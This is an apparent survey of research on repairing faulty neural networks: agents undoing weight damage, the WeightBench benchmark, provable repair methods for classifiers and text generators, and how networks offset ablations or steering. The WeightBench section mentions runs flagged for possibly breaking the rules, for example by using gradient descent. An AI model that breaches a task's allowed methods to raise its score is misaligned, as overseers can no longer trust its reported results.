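Without a hint, Astra restored none of the damaged weights in either model. The small gains in the table came from changes to undamaged weights. With the hint "Columns were swapped in a weight matrix," it found that SmolVLM's 12,288 columns form 16 blocks that normally resemble one another, and used that pattern to undo 1,531 of 1,536 swaps. Rows apparently offer no such pattern. Each row writes one coordinate of the language model's input, so its correct position depends on how the later layers use that coordinate. When both kinds of swap were present, Astra identified 767 of 768 column swaps and no row swaps, but it submitted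 the wrong version of its edit, so accuracy stayed the same.

Neither hint helped on LFM2-VL. Each result comes from a single session, and the SmolVLM sessions lasted six minutes, a fifth of the usual time, so these tests don't show that the swaps are impossible to find.

Reversing the sign of a row also leaves the size of every weight unchanged. Aluguvelly did this to a quarter of the rows in SmolVLM's projector, and accuracy was 25 percent when Astra finished, the same as guessing among four answers. In LFM2-VL, he reversed 40 rows in the language model and told Astra what kind of fault to look for. Astra found all 40 by comparing the rows with neighbouring layers, but set them to zero instead of reversing them again. These reversals alone had not lowered accuracy. Li's agent repaired a reversed sign in all three of its attempts, because the network had stored the mean of its normal activations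 and the measured mean was the exact negative of the stored one.

### Traces left by the damage itself

Astra did much better on faults that multiplied rows by a constant or added noise, but mostly because of how Aluguvelly had created them. Both models use 16-bit weights, which he kept in 32-bit files, so the last 16 bits of every undamaged weight are zero. Multiplying a weight by a factor such as 1.4 in 32-bit arithmetic makes some of those bits nonzero, which shows exactly which weights are damaged. The factor can also be recovered, because dividing by it turns the row back into 16-bit numbers.

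With these traces present, repairs raised SmolVLM's average accuracy from 38.5 to 83.9 percent, above the original 83.3. Aluguvelly then rounded the damaged weights to 16 bits. The damaged model still gave the same answer to every test question, but repairs now raised its accuracy only from 38.5 to 38.8 percent. In LFM2-VL, the gain shrank from about 17 points to 4. He recommends that every study of this kind include a rounded version. The noisy rows in Fan's experiment were already in 16-bit form, so the repair there did not depend on leftover bits.

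Rounded weights still contain some evidence of rescaling. Multiplying whole numbers by 1.4 and rounding never gives 2, 5 or 9, and rescaled rows have similar gaps in their values. Astra didn't look for these gaps in SmolVLM until a sentence in the prompt suggested comparing such patterns across rows. Accuracy then rose by 19.7 points on six new versions of the model, compared with 0.7 points after an irrelevant suggestion. But Aluguvelly already knew what the fault was when writing the useful suggestion.

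Here too, simpler methods were competitive. A fixed script recovered 40.6 of the 45.3 points that Astra had gained from unrounded SmolVLM weights. On rounded weights, ordinary gradient training of the projector gained 36.5 points, nearly twice as much as Astra with the hint. The training changed nearly every weight in the matrix and returned at most one to its original value. Training compensates for damage without identifying it, which is enough for someone who only wants to restore accuracy.

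### Removing one critical weight

Some language models depend heavily on a single weight. In an informal experiment, one person with a laptop set such a weight to zero in OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The weight is in the MLP output matrix of an early layer. After the change, the model placed Tokyo "in the ocean", and its perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text rose from 17.4 to 2,884.

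The experimenter then froze the model and trained one extra vector, adding it to the row that had contained the missing weight. Over 400 steps, training moved the damaged model's predictions toward those of the intact one. Perplexity fell to 25.2, which reversed about 93 percent of the damage on a logarithmic scale. The new vector barely resembled the original row, with a cosine similarity of about 0.13. Keeping only its 16 largest entries made the model much worse, so the correction is spread over many weights.

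This shows that a patch to one row can compensate for severe damage, but it did not test diagnosis, because the experimenter already knew which row to change. The experimenter ran it once, on one model, and did not test other abilities. The training also required the intact model, and anyone who has that model could copy the missing number from it instead.

Outlier scans require care because weights that look like errors may be critical to a healthy model. Fan's 27B model capped every weight beyond 15 times the median in 19 healthy matrices from early layers. Some of those weights may have been important, which would explain the 22 points it lost.

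### WeightBench

These studies use different faults and scores, so the agents' abilities are hard to compare. WeightBench, from Marasini and colleagues, gives five AI models a common set of 42 tasks. In 13 of them, the agent must repair a network, for instance by stopping repetitive output, reducing flattery or correcting a control program for a simulated physical system. The agent's access is much more restricted than in the experiments above, because it works mainly from the weights and gets only a limited number of measurements of the network's behavior.

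The score for each task is

S = G · e^(−2.23D) · (1 − 0.1u) · (1 − 0.1c)

G is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved, and D is the drop on a held-out benchmark such as MMLU. The terms u and c are the size of the edit and the computation used, each as a share of its budget. If an edit achieves 60 percent of the possible improvement, lowers the benchmark score by 10 percent, and uses half of the edit budget and all of the computation budget, it scores 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.41.

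Because the terms are multiplied, a useless edit scores zero no matter how small it is. But the formula penalizes serious collateral damage only lightly. A complete repair with no other penalties would still score 0.5 if it lowered the benchmark score by 31 percent.

| Model | All 13 repair tasks | Nine repair tasks, without reasoning loops | Recognising impossible edits | Runs held for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
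| DeepSeek v4-flash | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 13 of 42 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 7 of 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1 of 77 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 11 of 77 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | not run | 0.57 | 0.26 | 7 of 38 |

*Scores from 0 to 1. For the first four models, the nine-task scores follow from the published averages. The last column covers all five types of task.*

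Marasini and colleagues report repair scores from 0.19 to 0.57. GPT-6.1-sol scored highest, but it did not attempt the four tasks on reasoning loops. Those were the hardest, and only Opus and Sonnet scored above zero on any of them. When all models are compared on the same nine tasks, GPT-6.1-sol's lead over Sonnet shrinks from 0.19 to about 0.06.

Even this ranking is uncertain. An automatic audit flags runs that may have broken the rules, for example by using gradient descent, and each flagged run scores zero until a person reviews it. Nobody had reviewed any of the flagged runs, so all the scores are lower bounds, and Opus had many more flagged runs than Sonnet. Each task used a single random seed, and each Claude model attempted it twice, while the other models attempted it once.

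Five further tasks mix impossible edits with difficult but possible ones, and test whether an agent can tell a missing skill from a blocked one. The three Claude models scored between 0.485 and 0.500 on every task, about the same as random guessing. Scores from random guessing would probably vary more, so the models may have given the same verdict each time. DeepSeek and GPT-6.1-sol scored lower, but their judgement wasn't necessarily worse, because a flagged or unfinished run also counts as zero.

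A low score can also reflect the benchmark's rules. For half of the 42 tasks, the reference solution uses methods that the agents could not use, such as fitting weights by gradient descent. These reference solutions prove that the tasks can be solved, but not that an agent could solve them within the rules.

### Faults that arise in training

A model that makes an error like the one in comparing 9.8 and 9.11 has no undamaged version to restore. Someone has to decide what the model should do instead, and the weights involved in the error may also contribute to correct behavior.

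In *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen (2026) studied a fault in OmniLearned, a transformer with 3.3 million parameters that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. Adding one photon with a thousandth of a spray's momentum should hardly matter, but it reduced the share of sprays from W bosons that the model recognised from 80 to 54 percent. They used activation patching to trace most of the change to three attention heads. Restoring the output of one head removed 58 percent of the change, and restoring the other two individually removed 19 and 17 percent.

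The fault came from the training data. OmniLearned was trained on several datasets, one of which included fainter particles than another, and part of its task was to recognise which dataset an example came from. A faint photon was a reliable clue to the dataset, and adding one to an example lowered the model's probability for the correct dataset from 99 to 1.5 percent. An earlier model trained on only one of the datasets did not have the fault.

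The three heads were therefore doing what training had rewarded, whereas the noise in Fan's eight rows never served any purpose. The list-closing circuit that averages instead of counting is like the three heads, since it gives the right number of brackets on most lists. Removing the mechanism behind a learned error can also remove correct answers.

Learned faults are also harder to notice. The planted noise in the 27B model made every answer wrong, while OmniLearned still worked well on ordinary examples. Even planted faults become hard to detect when they do little harm. Li's agent declared four damaged vision transformers healthy, and their faults had lowered accuracy by only 1.4 to 2.6 points.

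Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues were still able to repair OmniLearned, using two separate methods. In one, they removed three directions they had found with sparse autoencoders. In the other, they let AI agents edit the weights with at most 50 queries to the model. Both methods removed almost all of the sensitivity to faint particles and left the model's other responses nearly unchanged. The agents did better when the researchers told them which behaviour to correct. In larger versions of OmniLearned, the same fault involves more attention heads.

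## Repairing a text classifier with a guarantee

After repairing OmniLearned, researchers had to test whether the repair had preserved its other responses. Provable repair methods instead make the required answers a condition of the repair. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for transformers that classify text. The user lists errors to correct and right answers to keep, and WARP looks for a small change to one inner layer that satisfies both lists. Its guarantee covers each listed text, unlike MERA's, which covers average accuracy on a task.

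### Margins and constraints

A classifier gives each class a score and chooses the highest. The margin of a text is the score of its correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so a positive margin means a right answer. WARP changes the matrix W in the layer just before the scores. Earlier layers turn the text into a vector v, and the scores are

s = Hσ(Wv + b) + c

Here σ is a nonlinear function applied to each coordinate, H has one row per class, and b and c are constants. The repair is the smallest change ΔW that meets two sets of constraints:

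margin ≥ 1 for every listed error

margin ≥ 0.3 for every listed right answer

ROME's formula sets no such limit for any single fact.

Because of σ, the margin isn't a linear function of W, which makes the problem hard to solve directly. WARP replaces the margin with its first-order approximation

margin(W + ΔW) ≈ margin(W) + (h_y − h_k)ᵀ J ΔW v

where h_y and h_k are the rows of H for the correct class and its strongest rival, and J is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of σ. The constraints are now linear in ΔW and the quantity to minimise is a sum of squares. This is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently. WARP applies the solution, recalculates the slopes and rivals, and solves again until every listed error has a true margin of at least 1. During the search, a listed error may fall short of its margin at a penalty, but the program allows no such exception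 for right answers.

WARP also restricts ΔW to the two output directions along which W stretches its input most. By Hsu and colleagues' formula, this leaves the solver 2 × 768 = 1,536 numbers to choose, the same as the number of weights in H when there are two classes. They chose the inner layer over H because it has 589,824 weights.

### An example with two weights

Suppose the layer has only two weights, w = (−0.5, −0.5), and there is no σ. The model classifies a review as positive if w·v is above zero and negative if it is below. The margin is w·v for a positive review and −w·v for a negative one.

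| Review | v | Correct class | Margin before | After repairing the error alone | After the full repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error to repair | (1, 1) | positive | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right answer to keep | (0, 1) | negative | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Review on neither list | (1, 0) | negative | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.3 |

To raise the first review's margin from −1 to 1, the two weight changes must add up to at least 2. The smallest such change is (1, 1), but it makes the model misclassify the second review. To keep the second review's margin at 0.3 or more, the second weight can rise by at most 0.2, so the smallest change becomes (1.8, 0.2) and the new weights are (1.3, −0.3). Both changes make the model misclassify the review on neither list, and that review's margin is worse under the change that protects the second review.

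Solving once is enough here because the margin is linear. Suppose instead that the margin is 2 tanh(w·v), and that w·v is 0 for the error. The slope at 0 is 2, so the linear approximation predicts that raising w·v to 0.5 will give a margin of 1, but the true margin is 0.924. Recalculating the slope at 0.5 and solving again raises w·v to 0.548 and the margin to 0.998. In the main experiments, WARP needed four to six rounds.

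### Results on reviews and logical inference

Hsu and colleagues tested WARP on BERT and DistilBERT, two older models with about 110 and 66 million parameters. The models judged either whether a sentence from a film review is positive (SST-2) or whether one sentence follows from another (RTE). The errors came from texts altered with typos, synonyms or added phrases to mislead a classifier. WARP corrected every listed error and kept every listed right answer, 800 for each SST-2 model and 200 for each RTE model.

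| Task and model | Errors repaired | Unlisted right answers kept | Unseen attacks, before | Unseen attacks, WARP | Unseen attacks, LoRA | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, DistilBERT | 108 of 108 | 91.4 | 22.3 | 69.0 | 56.7 | 33 |
| SST-2, BERT | 105 of 105 | 92.7 | 23.2 | 64.7 | 60.0 | 77 |
| RTE, DistilBERT | 47 of 47 | 83.8 | 37.4 | 44.1 | 32.3 | 9 |
| RTE, BERT | 50 of 50 | 86.2 | 39.3 | 47.9 | 40.6 | 15 |

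*Columns three to six in percent. LoRA trained a small addition to the same layer.*

LoRA repaired only 45.5 to 91.9 percent of the listed errors, but it kept 97 to 99 percent of the unlisted right answers, while WARP kept 84 to 93 percent. On RTE, WARP's accuracy on unseen attacks is still below the 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers.

The better results on SST-2 may be partly an artefact. The task has only two classes and the models got most of the attacked texts wrong, so reversing every answer would correct most of them. When Hsu and colleagues left out the list of right answers, DistilBERT scored 79.5 percent on unseen attacks but kept only 0.8 percent of the unlisted right answers, so it had reversed nearly all its answers. Listing 50 right answers raised the share kept to 52.9 percent. Listing 2,400 raised it to 95.8 percent, but accuracy on unseen attacks fell to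 64.3 percent.

For SST-2, the right answers, listed and unlisted, all came from Yelp reviews, whereas the attacked texts are sentences about films. A repair that reversed the model's answers about films and left its answers about Yelp reviews alone would therefore score well in every column. Testing the repaired model on ordinary film reviews would reveal this, but Hsu and colleagues don't report its accuracy on them.

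Taking the figures at face value, the SST-2 repair to DistilBERT does more good than harm only if at least 15 percent of incoming texts are attacks. For RTE, the share would have to be about 70 percent. (This ignores any ordinary errors that the repair happened to correct.)

### What the guarantee covers

For the listed errors, the guarantee is just a final test, since WARP stops successfully only after measuring the true margin of each one. Anyone can run the same test after ordinary training, and fine-tuning all layers also corrected every listed error in all four settings. The quadratic program makes a repair more likely to pass, but it may find no solution, as happened with BERT on RTE when Hsu and colleagues allowed only one output direction.

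The guarantee for right answers depends on the first-order approximation, so it also needs checking. On SST-2, 16 of the 1,600 listed right answers ended with a margin slightly below 0.3, though all were still right. Before the repair, WARP briefly fine-tunes W and H on eight examples to make the margins more sensitive to changes in W. It protects the answers the model gives after this step, which differed from the original DistilBERT's answers on about 2 percent of the listed Yelp reviews.

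A third guarantee covers a region around each repaired text. If ‖W‖ and ‖H‖ are the most that each matrix can stretch a vector, the answer stays the same as long as v moves by no more than

margin / (2 ‖W‖ ‖H‖)

This holds for every σ used in the experiments, since none has a slope above 1. But the region surrounds the internal vector v, and nobody has bounded how far v moves when a word changes. In practice the regions are too small to matter. In DistilBERT, only five of 1,207 unseen attacks on SST-2 produced a vector within 20 times the guaranteed distance from a repaired text. The bound is also very conservative, since random changes to v typically had to reach 25 times the guaranteed distance to reverse an answer.

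*Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) presents a method for repairing a network over a whole set of inputs. The method calculates bounds on the network's outputs over that set as a function of the new weights, then chooses weights that keep the bounds within the required limits. Tao and Thakur applied it to BERT sentiment classifiers and other networks.

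### Searching for new weights without a proof

Search-based repair tries new values for a few suspect weights and keeps the ones that work best. *REPTRAN* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method for transformers, but tests it on image classifiers and leaves its use on language models as an open question.

RepTran scores the weights in the last layer's MLP. A weight scores high if it strongly affects the output or the loss, and if its neuron is very active on the errors and its activation varies differently on errors than on correct answers. RepTran selects the top 472 of about 4.7 million weights. It then searches for new values for them using differential evolution, which maintains a population of candidates, mixes them at random and keeps the better ones. A candidate's score is its accuracy on inputs the model previously got right plus ten times its accuracy on inputs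 it got wrong, with partial credit for near misses.

Each of the 18 tests targeted one kind of error, such as mistaking one particular class for another. On new images, RepTran corrected 74.7 percent of the targeted errors on average and broke 1.5 percent of the right answers, in just under eight minutes. But right answers far outnumber targeted errors, so it broke roughly 130 right answers per test on average while correcting 15 targeted errors. In the test with the highest repair rate, it corrected 20 of 21 errors and broke about 82 of 9,118 right answers. RepTran may also have corrected other kinds of errors, but the repair would be worthwhile only if the user considered the targeted error much worse than the new ones.

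The number of weights selected seems to matter more than how RepTran chooses them. An older method, Arachne, selected 11 weights on average and corrected 17.1 percent of the errors. When Ishimoto and colleagues had a variant of Arachne select 472 weights, it did about as well as RepTran.

They also compared RepTran with PRoViT, which uses a solver to guarantee the listed repairs. The version of PRoViT that begins with brief fine-tuning had a repair rate about 5 percent higher than RepTran's and a break rate 20 percent lower, but it took 51 percent longer. A version without fine-tuning did not finish within 30 minutes in five of the nine tests with 200 classes.

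### Why generated text is harder

Repairing a two-class classifier takes one inequality per text. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens at every step, so prescribing an answer of 50 tokens would take about 2.5 million inequalities. Even then, the repair would force the model to give one particular answer when many others would be acceptable. Changing one token also affects the steps after it. If a repair changes the third token, the model computes different vectors from the fourth onward, and constraints calculated for the old continuation no longer apply. Finally, no one can list all the texts that the model should still write as it did before the repair.

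Researchers have enforced strict constraints on larger language models, but not on the text the models generate. In *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao and Thakur (2025) constrained Llama 3 and Qwen 3's integrated gradients, which measure how much each part of the input contributed to an output.

The WARP team followed in October 2026 with its own attempt at generated text, *FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). FORGE specifies only what the model should not write, so it doesn't need to define a right answer. A toxicity classifier scores the model's output as it grows and finds the point where the score first exceeds a threshold. FORGE then removes each of the last five tokens in turn to see which one contributes most to the score. At that position, it tries the model's 30 most likely tokens and sorts them into toxic and acceptable ones. A quadratic program changes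 the final matrix, which turns the model's last vector into token scores, so that the most likely acceptable token scores at least 0.1 higher than selected toxic ones. Further constraints protect the model's choices in neutral texts and at positions FORGE has already repaired. No σ follows this matrix, so the constraints are exact.

After each edit, the model writes the whole text again, and FORGE undoes the edit if toxicity has risen by more than 0.02. On GPT-2, 9 of 42 training prompts needed repair, and FORGE kept 16 edits and undid one. On 1,886 new prompts, average toxicity fell by 71 to 90 percent across five models of up to 3 billion parameters, and the difference in toxicity between demographic groups fell by 70 to 88 percent. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by 6 to 20 percent.

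The proof covers much less than these results suggest. It shows that one token scores higher than a few listed others at one position, provided that the text before it stays the same. A token outside the list could still score higher than all of them. The guarantee for whole texts allows toxicity to rise by 0.02 with each edit, and FORGE may make 15 edits per prompt, so a text could become 0.3 more toxic on a scale from 0 to 1 without violating the guarantee. This guarantee also applies only to the prompts used in the repair, and only when the model always picks the most likely token.

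Hsu and colleagues also tried FORGE with an editor adapted from AlphaEdit, which offers no proof for individual tokens. This editor reduced the difference between groups more than the quadratic program did in three of the five models, and raised perplexity less in all five.

A stronger guarantee is possible when every input can be listed and tested. In *CertiPatch*, a self-published study with one run per task, Uyar (2026) repaired the 410-million-parameter Pythia on yes-or-no questions that meet this condition. The method adds a correction to the activations while the model runs, searches for remaining errors and trains on them. After the repair, the model made no errors on any of the 10,000 comparisons of two-digit numbers, the 10,000 questions about the parity of four-digit numbers, or the 32,767 bracket strings of up to 14 characters. Because these tests covered every input, no separate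 proof is needed as long as the prompt format stays the same.

With six-digit numbers there are too many pairs to check them all, and the repaired model got 86.2 percent of a fixed sample of 80,000 right. Even the complete repairs had side effects. When Uyar had the model write longer replies to other yes-or-no prompts, the repairs for two-digit comparisons and brackets changed every reply, and the parity repair changed 12.5 percent of them.

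## How networks compensate for a changed component

Most of the corrections described so far change one part of a network and leave the rest as it was. But later layers compute their outputs from those of earlier layers, so their outputs change too, often in a way that offsets part of the correction's effect. Researchers call this self-repair, although it moves the network back toward its original output whether that output was right or wrong.

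*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, ICML 2024) measured self-repair by removing single attention heads from seven models: Pythia with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, three sizes of GPT-2, and Llama-7B.

### Removing one head

They first calculated the head's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the score of the correct next token. Rai and colleagues used much the same measure for bracket heads. Next, they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, reran the later layers, and recorded how far the score fell.

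self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head contributes 2.0 to the correct token's score. Replacing its output with its output on unrelated text, which contributes almost nothing to that token, changes its direct effect by about −2.0. If the score falls by only 1.4, self-repair is −1.4 − (−2.0) = 0.6, so the rest of the network has made up 30 percent of the head's lost contribution.

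Rushing and Nanda ran this test on up to a million tokens of ordinary text, then examined the 2 percent of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, which was usually incomplete on average and varied enormously from token to token. On some tokens, the right answer's score rose after the removal. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the direct effect had no clear relation to the loss.

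### Where the missing 0.6 comes from

Part of the compensation comes from normalisation. Before a model computes its token scores, it divides the final vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing an attention head tends to shorten the vector, because components that favour the same token partly point the same way. This makes the divisor smaller, so the contributions of the remaining components grow.

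Suppose the right token's score was 12 and removing the head alone would lower it to 10. If the smaller normalisation divisor then multiplies all scores by 1.03, the score becomes 10.3. The drop is 1.7 instead of 2.0, so normalisation supplies 0.3, or half, of the 0.6 compensation. It hardly affects which token comes first, because it multiplies rival tokens' scores by the same factor.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30 percent of a head's direct effect. They treat this figure as rough because they had to limit each token's share to between 0 and 100 percent to get usable averages. Elsewhere they describe the same 30 percent as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. In the example, normalisation restores 15 percent of the direct effect, which is 50 percent of the self-repair.

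The other 0.3 could come from a later neuron that lowers a token's score when an earlier head raises it. If the neuron subtracts 0.5 when the head is active and only 0.2 when it is not, the score recovers by 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most restored a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. Different neurons compensate on different texts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16 percent of the tokens.

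Backup heads, which contribute more when a task's main heads are removed, also help a network compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes one in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model should complete a sentence with "Mary" and not "John". The head normally adds 0.07 to the right name's lead over the wrong one, but it added 0.21 after the researchers removed the main heads for this task.

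### Whether the network reacts to the loss

A removal test can't distinguish a component that does nothing useful from one with a perfect backup. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) illustrates this with a component that adds x to an output and a later part that can also add to it. If the later part always cancels what the component adds, the output is zero with or without the component. If the later part adds nothing while the component works but adds x when it fails, the output is always x. Removing the component changes nothing in either case, although in the second it had been producing the entire output.

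Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, weakened a signal gradually instead of removing it. Their four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judged statements true or false, and one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of each model's preference for the right verdict. The strength λ of these neurons' signal is 1 in a normal run, 0 when it favours neither verdict, and −1 when it favours the wrong one. Between 1 and −1, a later component's contribution to the right verdict roughly followed a straight line:

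contribution = c + γλ

With c = 0.1 and γ = −0.4, the component contributes −0.3 in a normal run, −0.1 when the signal is at half strength and 0.1 when the signal is gone. If a backup responded only to a failure, its contribution would stay level at first and then jump as the signal weakened.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the main neurons. That proportion may not hold elsewhere, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components linked to words for truth and falsity. They conclude that self-repair is mostly opposition that is already present in the normal run and weakens along with the signal it opposes. Rushing and Nanda had thought a single explanation unlikely. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5 percent of the effect here, but this experiment replaced a signal with its opposite, which need not shorten the final vector as removing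 a head does. In GPT-2 Small, on the task with Mary and John, seven of the ten heads the researchers could test followed the same straight-line pattern, and all seven opposed the signal. Both tasks have one-word answers, so it is unknown whether the pattern holds for longer text.

### What this means for finding and correcting faults

Removal tests can understate what a component does. A researcher who relied on removal alone would credit the head in the example with 1.4 instead of 2.0, and might discard a head whose loss the network makes up completely. Rushing and Nanda think that searches for circuits mostly survive this problem, because a few components matter far more than the rest and still stand out. Borderline components are more likely to end up in the wrong group. (The redundancy that Sandoval claimed for even-numbered heads is different, since those heads would all do the same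 work in a normal run.)

The network can also partly undo a correction. Suppose a faulty head adds 2.0 to the score of a wrong answer that leads by 1.6. If nothing else changed, removing the head would put the right answer ahead by 0.4. But if later components restore 0.6 of the wrong answer's lead, the wrong answer stays ahead by 0.2. The network can similarly counteract an attempt to strengthen a head. When Rushing and Nanda added three times the output of one GPT-2 Medium head to that head's input, the head's direct effect fell.

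The share of a change that the network offsets varies so much between tokens that any fixed strength will be too weak for some inputs and too strong for others. If the share were always 30 percent, one could lower a wrong answer's score by 2.0 by aiming for a reduction of about 2.9. Because it varies, the strength should be chosen based on the final answers over many examples, as in RASteer and MERA.

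Self-repair is a poor explanation for why the SAE changes in the triage study altered no verdicts. If self-repair were as uneven as Rushing and Nanda observed, a few verdicts would probably have changed.

### Stronger compensation in smaller models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. On the task with Mary and John, they removed heads that find the right name until the direct loss was about 0.8 logits in each model.

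| Pythia model | Direct loss | Loss in the final output | Share made up (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32 |

*Losses in the right name's lead over the wrong one, in logits. A negative loss means that the lead grew. The last column follows from the other two.*

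The three smallest models recovered slightly more than the entire loss. When Gupta and colleagues held the compensating heads in the 410M model at their original outputs, the final loss rose from −0.07 to 0.73, which confirms that those heads were responsible for the recovery.

The difference comes partly from heads that lower the score of a name the model is about to repeat. In a normal run, these heads reduce the right name's lead by 1.1 logits in the 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model. When the name-finding heads fail, a drop in this suppression can therefore raise the right name's lead much more in the small model.

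Networks also compensate for changes to their weights. Storing each weight of ten heads in the 410M model in only 4 bits, with deliberately crude rounding, reduced the heads' direct contribution by 1.70 logits but the final output by only 0.54. With better rounding, the share of the loss that reached the output rose from 55 percent in the 410M model to 91 percent in the 12B model, though not steadily at the sizes between. These results all concern one simple task, and compensation evidently has limits, since thousands of successive ROME edits can make a model collapse.

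### Damping of small disturbances

Networks also weaken small changes to their activations that don't remove any component. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, turned the residual stream vector at an early layer slightly toward another direction, keeping its length the same, and measured the change in the second-to-last layer. Small turns had almost no effect on that layer. "Error correction" in their title refers to the network's own damping of these changes, not to correcting wrong answers.

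A model that represents more features than its vectors have dimensions cannot keep all the features at right angles, so each active feature slightly activates others. Later layers need to suppress this noise while letting real features through. In theory, they should therefore respond more readily to a change in activations along one feature's direction than to a change along a mixture of two.

To test this, the researchers measured how far they had to push before the later layer responded clearly, using pairs of directions and mixtures of them. They fitted the curve

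(x/a)ᵖ + (y/b)ᵖ = 1

where x and y are the parts of the push along the two directions, and a and b are the pushes needed along each direction alone. If a and b are both 1, an equal mixture needs a push of length 2^(1/2 − 1/p). That is exactly 1 when p is 2, so the network treats the mixture like the pure directions. When p is above 2, the mixture needs a larger push.

In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 for directions taken from contrasting sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and 2.19 for SAE features. For random directions and differences between unrelated texts, p stayed close to 2. It was also above 2 for contrasting sentences in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, and gradually turning those directions toward random ones brought p back to about 2.

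The preference is consistent but small. At p = 2.3, an equal mixture needs a push only 5 percent larger. The preference may be stronger for the model's true features, which the tested directions only approximate. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that the damping could reflect a more general robustness. In preliminary searches, they also found directions with a high p that did not behave like features.

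For steering, the damping matters more than this 5 percent, because a weak vector added at an early layer may have no effect until its strength passes some threshold. The triage vector in Qwen 2.5 7B helped only at higher strengths, but damping is a less likely reason in that case, because the vector acted at layer 23 of 28 and damping is weaker when fewer layers follow.

### Returning to the topic while steering continues

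A model can also compensate in the text it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models everyday questions while steering every generated token toward an unrelated topic. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability while being steered with an SAE feature for body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, with a stray reference to optics.

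Llama-3.3-70B restarted this way in 7.4 percent of its 4,877 steered answers, according to a language model judge. In 3.8 percent of all the steered answers, the last attempt was better than the first. That rate was below 1 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and for Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

McKenzie and colleagues ran several controls to test whether the restarts involved anything more than ordinary continuation of the text. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart, so the models don't restart on these questions by habit. They then gave unsteered Llama-3.3-70B the beginning of an off-topic answer to continue. It restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, and about 95 percent of those restarts improved the answer. In comparable runs with steering, it restarted in 2 to 3 percent of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. Off-topic text is therefore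 enough to cause a restart, even if the model doesn't detect the steering vector internally.

Staying on topic after the restart is harder to explain this way. McKenzie and colleagues scored the relevance of the text after the restart in 447 successful recoveries, with steering still active, and the average was 54.5 out of 100. When they instead gave the steered model an equally long on-topic passage from an unsteered answer to continue, the continuation scored 30.4. Without such a passage, the steered model's text scored 8.7. Relevant context therefore accounts for almost half of the improvement over 8.7, and they attribute the rest to more specific context or to an internal mechanism.

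Selection may explain some of the remainder, because the 447 recoveries were included only if they had succeeded, while the continuations they were compared with were not filtered for success. Generating new continuations from the words "Wait, I made a mistake!" would make the comparison fairer.

Another control gives more direct evidence of an internal mechanism. Setting 26 SAE features associated with self-correction to zero reduced successful recoveries from 3.8 to 2.8 percent, while zeroing similar random features did not reduce them. On new questions, zeroing the self-correction features reduced the rate from 5.0 to 3.8 percent, but each group had only about 240 answers, so the difference is roughly 12 recoveries versus 9.

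### What the size differences suggest

Small models seem less likely than large ones to openly restart when steered, but the Pythia results suggest that they may silently offset more of a change. Someone correcting a small model can easily see a restart in the output, but can detect silent compensation only by comparing the expected change in the scores with the actual one.

The evidence that restarts depend on model size is weak. McKenzie and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of size from the effects of architecture and training. They also steered Llama-3.3-70B about 41 percent of the way through its layers, compared with 48 to 62 percent in the other models, which left it a larger share of its layers in which to recover. They counted only restarts stated in the output, so the smaller models may have recovered in ways the judge did not record.

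When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction, it restarted its answers more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. They did not test any small model trained to reason at length, such as Qwen3.5-0.8B, which often writes "Wait" even without steering.

These experiments removed working parts, added disturbances or steered toward irrelevant topics. None measured how much of a useful correction a network undoes. RASteer's bracket heads would allow a direct test, because the method already measures what each head adds to the score in models with 0.12 to 7 billion parameters. The test would compare the predicted increase in the right token's lead from strengthening the heads with the actual increase in the final output.
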